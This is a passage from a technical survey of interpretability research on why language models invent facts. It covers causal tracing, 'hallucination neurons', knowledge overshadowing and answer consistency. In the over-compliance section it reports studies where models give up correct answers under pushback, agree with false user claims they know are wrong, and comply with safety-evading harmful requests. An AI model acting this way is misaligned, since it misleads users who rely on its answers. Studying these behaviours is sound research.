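These shares depend on the 1% threshold, which is generous. A fact can pass while ranking only 300th among all tokens, so some of the selection errors may really be weak recall. The method can also make the opposite mistake, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. If a model stores a fact in a form that the lens can't decode, the method counts the fact as missing.

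Yu and colleagues therefore added an intervention. They put random noise on the subject's tokens, kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer, and patched activations between the original and noisy runs. The components with the largest effects were mostly lower MLP layers at the subject for errors they had classed as missing knowledge, and mostly upper attention layers at the last token for selection errors. This agrees with the classification from the logit lens, although a model that gets an answer right because of random noise may not be recalling it in the usual way.

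They also looked for signs that someone could see without classifying the error first:

| Average over the three models | Missing knowledge | Failed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise that left the wrong answer in front | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the next token) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

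The association measures how closely the model's input vectors for two names match. Subjects in the missing-knowledge group have weaker associations with everything, as expected for obscure people and places. The clearest difference is in the third row, where selection errors were much easier to change, probably because the right answer was already close behind the wrong one. Uncertainty is less useful because Yu and colleagues' averages differ only slightly between the groups, and in the opposite direction to their claim that models are less certain when knowledge is missing.

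### Training the two steps separately

Yu and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a repair. For a question whose right answer is $y$ and to which the model gave the wrong answer $y'$, they added this term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\ell\in L_m}\log p_m^{\ell}(y) \;-\; \sum_{\ell\in L_a}\log\frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')}$$

Here $p_m^{\ell}$ and $p_a^{\ell}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens computes from the MLP and attention outputs at layer $\ell$. The first sum trains a chosen range of MLP layers to retrieve the right answer. The second trains a range of attention layers to give it a higher probability than the wrong one.

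They trained each model on questions it had got wrong, then measured how many paraphrases of those questions it now got right ("fixed") and how many of its originally correct answers stayed correct ("kept"). The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

| Model | Training | Natural Questions: fixed | Kept | TruthfulQA: fixed | Kept |
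|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Ordinary | 41.8% | 82.3% | 44.1% | 96.5% |
| | Targeted | 47.6% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Ordinary | 37.9% | 89.9% | 34.7% | 96.7% |
| | Targeted | 46.9% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | Ordinary | 34.4% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 92.3% |
| | Targeted | 43.8% | 89.4% | 49.7% | 95.8% |

The targeted training fixed more errors than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, usually without more damage to other answers. But every question in the "fixed" columns is a paraphrase of one whose answer the model had just seen in training, and the model still got more than half of these paraphrases wrong. The results show that the method teaches specific facts better, but not that the model invents fewer facts on new questions.

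### Links between early and late failures

Later work suggests that the two steps are less independent than this diagnosis implies. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 18 and 20, which extract facts about an entity, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Raising the "unknown" feature at the entity's last token reduced this attention even for known entities, and raising the "known" feature increased it. An upper attention head can therefore fail to extract a fact because an earlier layer represented the name as unknown. When an error is traced to upper attention, it makes sense to check what the middle layers passed on before trying to repair the attention heads.

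In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues identified attention heads involved in recalling facts. They removed connections from GPT-2 one at a time and built circuits from those whose removal made the model less likely to produce a known fact. The circuits contained "mover" heads, which carry information from the subject to the last token, and "relation" heads, which respond to what the question asks about the subject. When GPT-2 hallucinated, the circuit either lacked an effective mover head or had one that picked up the wrong information.

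Some of these circuits recalled facts better on their own than as part of the whole model. For new facts about which language a country speaks, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens 16% of the time when all of GPT-2 Medium was running, and 75% of the time when only the circuit was. This may be because other components interfere with facts the model has stored. But for facts about the colour of a fruit's inside, the rate fell from 93% to 13%, and the average over all 14 kinds of knowledge barely changed (44% against 47%).

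### Common facts that override rare ones

Interference is easiest to recognise when the wrong answer would be right for someone more famous. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about a lesser-known man called Elon Ganor. The name "Elon" and words about technology together activated an association with Elon Musk strong enough to override the rest of the prompt. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, and it can happen even when all the training data are correct.

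Because nobody knows exactly what large models have seen in training, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained small ones on invented facts. Each prompt had four tokens of background and one token that distinguished it from the others. In the simplest setting, five prompts with the same background shared a common answer, and a sixth had a rare answer. The measure of overshadowing was

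$$\text{RO} = \frac{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common prompt})}$$

If a model gives the common answer to 60% of rare prompts and 80% of common ones, RO is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by the rate on common prompts corrects for a model that hasn't fully learned the common facts.

In most settings, RO rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. In Huang and colleagues' explanation, most of the training error comes from the common prompts at first, so training concentrates on them and the model applies their answer to the rare prompts too. Once the model has learned the common prompts, the rare ones make up more of the remaining error, and training starts to correct them. Larger models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) began overshadowing earlier but recovered sooner. With more training data, recovery took longer because there were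 more rare facts to learn.

That suggests why a finished chatbot might still have the problem. Its training data contain a huge number of rare facts, and training may end before the model has learned to distinguish them all. This is a hypothesis, because the models in the experiments trained repeatedly on the same short random sequences, while commercial models learn from text that states facts in many different ways.

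Changes in the circuits suggest that recovery involves more attention to the distinguishing token. As overshadowing declined, attention heads appeared that gave this token more than 0.2 of their attention, which is more than it would get if attention were spread evenly over a five-token prompt. When overshadowing increased, some of these heads disappeared. In the Ganor example, the corresponding failure would be too little attention to the surname.

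Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in a 410-million-parameter model by removing the connections outside the circuit. The pruned model gave the rare answer where the full model had given the common one. But they show only a few examples, and they chose the amount of pruning that most favoured the rare answer, so the method was likely to succeed on those prompts.

Bhatia and colleagues studied the same competition in natural language, layer by layer. In one example from Qwen 3, the model had to interpret a word as referring to a river, but an association with money began to compete in layer 15 and had won by layer 28. They call the layer where the error becomes inevitable the commitment layer. They also measured the strength of the correct associations as a share of all the active ones, so a correct association of strength 3 and a wrong one of strength 1 would give a score of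 0.75. Models with lower average scores hallucinated more (correlation −0.863). However, the score comes from the last layer, right before the output, where a weak correct association is almost the same thing as a wrong answer, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can also invent a fact when the prompt contains the right one. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, using facts from databases. Software usually turns such facts into text before giving them to a model, so a film's release year might become "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The researchers gave Llama 2 7B Chat 5,000 questions about films, each with up to 20 of these facts, including the one that answered the question.

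Their first measure shows where attention goes while the model writes its answer. It takes the share of attention on the facts that connect the question directly to the right answer, subtracts the share on everything else, and averages over all heads and layers. If the direct facts receive 86% of the attention, the score is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, which is close to the median. The second measure compares the model's internal state at each of the $T$ answer tokens with the supplied facts:

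$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(h_t, g_i)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation near the end of the model and $g_i$ represents one supplied fact. A low score means the activation doesn't closely match any of the supplied facts. Li and colleagues divided the answers at the median of each measure and counted the hallucinations in each group. They repeated this for questions that combine two facts and for questions about tables.

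| Attention | Match with supplied facts | One fact | Two facts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on direct facts | Strong | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| More spread out | Strong | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| More spread out | Weak | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Concentrated on direct facts | Weak | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

For either kind of attention, a weak match always goes with more errors. Attention is less consistently related to errors. When the match is weak, concentrated attention goes with fewer errors on one-fact questions but far more on two-fact questions. Li and colleagues describe the direct facts as shortcuts, but on a one-fact question the direct fact is the evidence the model should use. *PRISM* (2026) describes nearly the opposite problem when a model's memory conflicts with the prompt. Attention was spread over general words instead of focused on the decisive evidence,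 so the model gave the memorised answer. We can learn little from the table results, because the model got more than 80% of the questions wrong in every group.

Li and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward (MLP) layers rely on memory instead of using the facts in the prompt. Their evidence is indirect because the activation they measured also contains what attention added. They changed nothing inside the model, so they could not test whether memory supplied the wrong answers. Replacing a fact in the prompt with a false one would be a simple test, because an answer from memory should stay the same.

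A classifier that used only these two measures detected hallucinations on one-fact questions with an AUROC of 83% for Llama 2 7B and 85% for Qwen2.5 7B. The best of six alternatives scored 69% and 50%. However, calculating the measures as Li and colleagues define them requires knowing which supplied facts lead to the right answer. That information isn't available when a chatbot answers a new question, so a practical detector would need another way to find the relevant facts.

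### Do doubt and recall use the same parts?

If one mechanism recalls facts and a separate one estimates whether the model can recall them correctly, developers could strengthen the second without affecting the first. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the mechanisms are separate in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share of correct answers. They used the probe's output $p$ to measure the model's confidence.

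They then used causal tracing on up to 100 factual questions per model. They blanked out the subject's tokens with zeros instead of noise, and after each restoration they recorded both the probe's confidence and the probability $m$ of the right answer. If the same places matter for both, the two should recover in proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

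If a restoration raises confidence from 0.2 to 0.5, halfway back to 0.8, it should therefore also bring the right answer's probability halfway back. This prediction usually explained more than 60% of the variation. Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. The changes in confidence predicted the changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though they explained a median of only 33% of the variation.

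They conclude that recall and uncertainty largely share circuits. I would claim only that the two share locations. One layer contains thousands of neurons, so two separate mechanisms could occupy the same layer. The probe also reads the end of the model, so damage to recall would probably affect the probe's output whatever the mechanism for uncertainty. The heads that carried the answer to the last token were often in different layers from those that carried the confidence, which suggests at least some separation.

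The study also leaves out many of the cases that matter most here, because it dropped questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less. These included questions that the models answered wrongly with confidence, and on some of those the probe seemed to follow the model's wrong answer. There were exceptions among the remaining questions too. On one that asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the probe more confident but made the right answer, also "Google", less likely.

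The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show separate groups of features for naming a sport and for declining to answer, which supports the idea of two mechanisms. But steering Gemma 2 affected both refusals and the attention heads that retrieve facts. On this evidence, anyone who strengthens a model's tendency to decline should check that it still answers the questions it answered correctly before.

### Diagnosing one invented answer

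None of these studies tested a complete diagnosis, but someone investigating an open model could combine their methods with a few changes to the prompt:

1. Ask the question again with different wording and random seeds. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for an error that persists through all such changes, and "semantic illusion" for one where the model knows the fact but its answer depends on the phrasing. If the right answer appears more often than luck would explain, the model has probably stored the fact. If it never appears, the fact may be absent or just inaccessible.
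2. If the prompt contains a source, change the relevant fact in it. If the answer doesn't change, the model is probably ignoring the source.
3. Ask the same question about an invented name. If the model declines for that name but invents an answer for the real one, familiarity may have suppressed the refusal. To test this, lower the "known entity" feature and see whether the model now declines.
4. Look for the right answer in the activations at the last token of the subject's name, preferably with more than one lens. If it doesn't appear, suspect missing knowledge. If it does, patch the later attention heads to see whether they fail to select it.
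5. Check whether the wrong answer would be right for a better-known person or thing. If so, remove the words that distinguish the two. An answer that stays the same suggests that the model was giving those words too little weight.
6. Change the suspected component in the original model, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size, as Ferrando and colleagues did with ten random features.

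An invented fact may have more than one cause. The Karpathy answer probably involved both a missing fact and a failed check, and an internal repair could fix only the check.

Only the failed check has evidence from a commercial model, and that model dates from 2024. The comparison of missing knowledge with failed selection used models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, the controlled experiments on overshadowing used models of at most 2.8 billion, and the study of database facts used models of at most about 7 billion. The mix of causes may be quite different in current models, since it varied widely among the three that Yu and colleagues tested.

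## Finding neurons that predict hallucination

Tracing invented facts one prompt at a time is slow, and the cause may differ between prompts. A quicker approach is to record every neuron while a model answers many questions, then look for neurons that contribute more when the answer is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this with six open models in *H-Neurons* (2025). They found that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 was enough to predict many of the false answers, and called these "hallucination-associated" neurons H-Neurons.

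Finding neurons that predict hallucination could mean any of three things. The neurons may predict errors without causing them. Changing them may change the model's output. Or they may be the main source of hallucination, in which case removing them would largely stop the model from inventing facts. The evidence for these claims differs a lot, so it helps to judge them separately.

### From sampled answers to a list of neurons

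Gao and colleagues selected the neurons like this:

1. Ask the model general-knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA, ten times each with random sampling. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without declining.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the answer tokens, which state the fact itself ("Austin", not "The answer is").
3. At each token $t$, measure the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the whole output of its MLP layer:

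$$c_{k,t} = \frac{\lVert a_{k,t}\,v_k\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_j a_{j,t}\,v_j \big\rVert}$$

4. Average each neuron's $c_{k,t}$ over the answer tokens to get $\bar c_k$, and do the same separately for the other tokens.
5. Train a classifier that gives each neuron a weight $\theta_k$ and predicts the probability of a false answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k \theta_k \bar c_k}}$$

6. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

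As before, $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $v_k$ is the fixed vector it adds to the stream. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.5 to a layer output of length 10, its share is 0.05. The shares don't have to add up to 1, because contributions can cancel. A share also doesn't depend on direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can have the same share as one that pushes away from it.

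The training objective in step 5 is

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_k|\theta_k|$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for the answer tokens of a false answer and 0 for all other tokens, including the answer tokens of a true answer. This discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to give good detection while preserving the model's accuracy on TriviaQA when they suppressed the selected neurons.

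One weakness is that the true and false answers come from different questions. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably mention more obscure people and places, so a neuron could predict errors just by responding to rare names.

### How well the neurons predict errors

Gao and colleagues compared their classifiers with others trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both kinds on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Each cell gives the accuracy with the selected neurons, then with random ones.

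| Model | Selected neurons per million | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4% / 61.7% | 71.5% / 56.1% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0% / 61.1% | 71.3% / 56.8% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9% / 62.0% | 70.7% / 59.7% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6% / 65.2% | 68.6% / 58.5% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
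| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 63.3% / 53.0% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7% / 68.4% | 67.2% / 58.9% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 neurons per million is only about nine neurons, so 70.1% on TriviaQA is impressive. But on questions about invented things, the same neurons did worse than randomly chosen ones. Gao and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that the selected neurons did better in every setting. A detector built from so few neurons may fail on a new kind of question, even one where errors seem easy to spot.

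In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the method on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. They trained a classifier for each model on each of three datasets, and the classifiers still detected hallucinations. For Gemma, AUROC was 81% on TriviaQA, 97% on BioASQ and 63% on Natural Questions. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower. A classifier trained on Gemma's TriviaQA answers also scored 87% on BioASQ without further training. Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones on two datasets, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, a different measure. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy for Gemma was 71%, below the original 77%.

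Detection gets much worse when the new questions differ more from the training questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. The average AUROC was 78% when the classifier had trained on the same kind of question and 56% when it had not. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 21% on moral judgement, so it tended to rate right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones. These results are compatible with the successful transfer from TriviaQA to BioASQ, because both datasets ask a model to recall facts. Judging whether a financial news sentence is positive is a different task, and a mistake in it is not much like making up a fact.

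The claim that these neurons predict errors therefore survives, but only for questions fairly similar to those used to find them.

### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 (switched off) and 3 while the models responded to four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|
| A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
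| A question with a passage of made-up information | Giving the passage's answer |
| Pushback after a correct answer: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Changing to a wrong answer |
| A harmful request designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. Gao and colleagues report an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) increased compliance by roughly nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. With pushback, compliance in Gemma 3 4B rose and then fell as the factor increased.

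They interpret the neurons as representing over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. On this view, a model invents a birthday for much the same reason that it abandons a correct answer under pressure, which is to give users what they seem to want. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards guessing. If the interpretation is right, a single repair could reduce several kinds of bad answer.

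The experiments don't establish this. They don't compare the results with scaling random neurons, which may have caused some of the same change. The reported results also don't show whether scaling changed how often the models invented facts, which is the behaviour the neurons were selected to predict. The test with made-up passages is ambiguous too, because following a supplied document is often the right thing to do. If switching the neurons off makes a model rely less on documents, it could cause more errors when the document is correct.

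Gao and colleagues also did not measure how suppressing the neurons affects the model's helpfulness. They say that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control, and that reducing hallucination while keeping the model useful is a critical challenge. A model that complies less might also decline more questions it could have answered.

Some independent evidence links false statements to giving in to users. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and stating a falsehood use overlapping attention heads in twelve open models. But agreeing with a user's opinion used a separate set of directions in the activations, which is evidence against a single general tendency to please. Lying also differs from most hallucination, because a model that lies has the right answer available.

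### Signs of the neurons before fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues found signs that over-compliance begins in pretraining, before developers train a model to be a helpful assistant. They applied the classifiers trained on chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models, which had only been pretrained. AUROC was well above chance for all six models on all three datasets of real questions, and for the Mistral models it exceeded 86% on TriviaQA.

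They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed each neuron's input and output weights, then ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Randomly chosen neurons would average about 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, so they were among the neurons that fine-tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, a statistically significant but much weaker tendency.

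This is good evidence that the signal for predicting errors already exists after pretraining, but weaker evidence that over-compliance does. The four compliance tests used chat models, whereas a base model continues text without having learned to treat it as a request. In the base model, the neurons could represent something simpler, such as unfamiliarity with a name, and fine-tuning could then connect that to the decision to answer.

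### Why sparse regression picks arbitrarily

The method produces a short list of neurons even when many others carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B make identical contributions on every answer, and the classifier fits the data best when their weights add up to 2. Any split of that total gives the same predictions, so only the penalty can make one split better than another.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
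|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The sparse penalty adds up absolute weights, so it is the same however the weight is split between A and B. But if B's contributions happen to be 1% larger than A's in one sample of answers, a weight of 1.98 on B alone has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, and the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on B. In another sample, A's contributions might be slightly larger, and all the weight would go to A. Each time, a researcher would find one "hallucination neuron" and miss the other.

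A penalty on squared weights divides the weight almost equally between A and B in both samples, which would show that they are interchangeable. But it also gives nearly every neuron in the model some weight, so it doesn't produce a short list. The elastic net combines the two penalties and tends to keep or drop similar neurons together.

### Different samples give different neurons

Cavus and colleagues checked whether this happens with real H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B. For each of the three datasets, they looked for unselected neurons whose contributions correlated strongly with those of a selected one (above 0.7 or below −0.7). They also repeated the selection on five resamples of the training data and compared the selected neurons with those that ranked highest under the squared penalty.

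| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a close correlate | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked under squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close substitute. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share about six neurons, so roughly four out of ten change with the sample. Vaddi and Vaddi got almost the same overlap (0.467) by changing only the random seed, and they take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The overlap does show that the selection is far from random, but the lists change too much to identify exactly which neurons matter.

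The lists also depended on the dataset. TriviaQA's list shared four neurons with BioASQ's and one with Natural Questions', while the BioASQ and Natural Questions lists shared none. Yet a classifier trained on BioASQ scored 65% on Natural Questions, and one trained on Natural Questions scored 81% on BioASQ. Since the signal transfers between datasets whose lists have no neurons in common, it must be spread over many more neurons than either list contains.

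*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found the same redundancy on medical questions with a different method. It trained classifiers on neuron activations from a single layer in each of four models, taken just before the answer began. With 500 random neurons from that layer, AUROC was within one percentage point of the best result for every model. Selected neurons did clearly better only when the classifier could use fewer than about 50. Gao and colleagues' selected neurons beat equally small random groups, which shows that each one is unusually informative, but a few hundred ordinary neurons may contain the same information.

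The medical result is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron 7B got 74% of questions wrong on one medical exam and 5% wrong on a set of questions about research papers. A classifier can therefore do well partly by identifying which dataset a question comes from, which it could do using almost any 500 neurons. Meditron's AUROC was 80% on the pooled questions but 61% and 58% within the two sets of exam questions. The problem is smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC was at least 78% within every dataset.

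This evidence suggests that the selected neurons are only a sample from a larger group that carries the hallucination signal. A few may still deserve individual study. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's list for BioASQ, which is very unlikely to be chance. Nobody has yet reported the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

### Switching the neurons off

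If H-Neurons cause false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate, or at least make it abstain more. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 questions, repeated with five random seeds. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
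| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

On TriviaQA, switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 points, or 12 questions in 500. Switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the selected ones.

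The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that hallucination increased, because the grading software counted refusals as wrong. Gemma may have refused some questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts such refusals, and counting them separately from false answers would test it. Damage to the model's other abilities could explain a small drop equally well, but Cavus and colleagues didn't check for it.

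Two other studies found essentially no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed the neurons in three models, which raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points instead of lowering it. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted changes with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant difference in any of them, although a few combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinations to test on.

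The best evidence that switching neurons off can help comes from work on fabricated references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5 32B that predict errors in each part of a citation. They selected neurons with the elastic net on 20 resamples and kept only those selected in more than 60% of them. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part, out of about 1.77 million. The table shows how often each part was correct.

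| Part of the citation | Unchanged | Its own neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (the reference's permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose by more than six points for titles and authors but fell for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. Switching off so few random neurons also lowered title accuracy by a surprising 16 points, which suggests that results on a sample this small vary a lot. The effects weren't specific either, since switching off the "year" neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, nearly as much as switching off the "author" neurons did.

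Chen and colleagues also amplified the "title" neurons fourfold, and the accuracy of titles fell to 4.7%. But the accuracy of every other part also fell, to 11% or less, and they didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so the model may simply have stopped working properly.

Scaling these neurons therefore probably changes how readily a model goes along with a prompt, but there is little evidence that it controls how often the model invents facts. The failures don't rule out that the neurons are part of a larger group that causes false answers. If two neurons both promote false answers, switching off one leaves the other working, just as backup heads take over in the indirect-object circuit. Cavus and colleagues propose comparing the selected neurons with their close correlates to show whether the selected ones have any special role. A stronger test would switch off each whole group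 of correlated neurons and count false answers and refusals separately.

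## Finding why a model contradicts itself

Researchers need thousands of answers labeled true or false to find neurons that predict false answers, but they can spot a contradiction without labels. A contradiction also gives them a ready-made comparison for activation patching, because the same model has given two different answers when only one part of the prompt, such as its wording or language, has changed.

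### Measuring disagreement

Suppose a model answers five rewordings of a question with A, A, A, B and B. These answers form ten pairs. Three pairs match on A and one matches on B, so the answers agree in 4 of 10 pairs, or 40%. If $n_a$ of the $n$ answers are $a$, the general formula is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of answers that match the most common one. Here that is 3 of 5, or 60%. It would also be 60% for A, A, A, B, C, but the pairwise score would fall to 30%. The demonstration puts all the rewordings into one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and repeat them. Starting a new conversation for each wording avoids this.

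Neither measure reflects accuracy, so a model that answers B five times scores 100% on both even if B is false.

Some disagreement comes from the random choice of tokens, not the wording. Suppose the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, however the question is phrased. Two answers then agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If only 40% of the pairs among five answers agree, that is therefore no evidence that the wording matters. Researchers can remove this noise by always taking the most probable token, or ask each version of the question many times and compare the distributions of answers.

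*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) did the latter for four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. For each fact it collected ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, converted them into English, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between languages:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\tfrac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\tfrac{Q(a)}{M(a)}}$$

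$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of answers, and $M$ is their average. With this logarithm, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Two small samples from the same distribution will rarely match exactly, so the distance between languages needs to be compared with the distance between two samples in one language. This comparison matters most for languages with little training text, where *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found significantly more variation from run to run.

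### Different wording

Rewordings that cause wrong answers look much like those that don't. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that the rewordings that caused wrong answers were slightly longer and had somewhat more complex syntax, but length alone didn't clearly separate the two groups.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 3B as it counted repeated items. The right answer was 10. Two phrasings of the instruction produced 10, two produced 8 and one produced 14, so only 2 of the 10 pairs of phrasings agreed. For the phrasing that produced 14, the logit lens showed "10" entering layer 26, a late layer that helps write the answer. It showed the same "10" for one of the phrasings that the model answered correctly. Something else in the residual stream must have differed between the two, and an earlier layer must have put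 it there. The researchers could not explain all five cases with a single mechanism.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced part of the problem in MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about medical images, to one feature in layer 17. This feature responded differently to questions asking whether a finding was present and questions asking whether a doctor could exclude it. On one example where the answer flipped, patching the feature recovered 28% of the change in the margin between "yes" and "no", against 8% for control features, so most of the change came from elsewhere. Switching the feature off would also be risky, since the model needs to distinguish the two kinds of question.

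Two studies tried to correct sensitivity to wording in Llama 2 7B Chat. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, trained a classifier for each attention head and MLP layer to predict whether the model's answers to two rewordings would agree, using the component's output at the end of each. Classifiers for the early layers did little better than guessing, and the most accurate ones were for components in layers 11 to 32. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the components with the most accurate classifiers towards their average on prompts with consistent answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LF-Steering*, instead adjusted sparse autoencoder features in a single layer. They chose the features whose activations differed most between a wording the model answered correctly and one it got wrong.

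The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the first three tasks, the figure after ± is the standard deviation across wordings of the instruction, so lower is more consistent. For the last two, the second figure is the average similarity between answers to rewordings, so higher is more consistent.

| | Yes/no questions | Sentiment | Same meaning? | Sports facts | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
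| Unchanged | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 50.8 / 0.79 | 73.3 / 0.73 |
| Vector from one example | 55.7 ± 11.6 | 89.4 ± 4.5 | 49.5 ± 17.4 | 57.3 / 0.79 | 73.8 / 0.79 |
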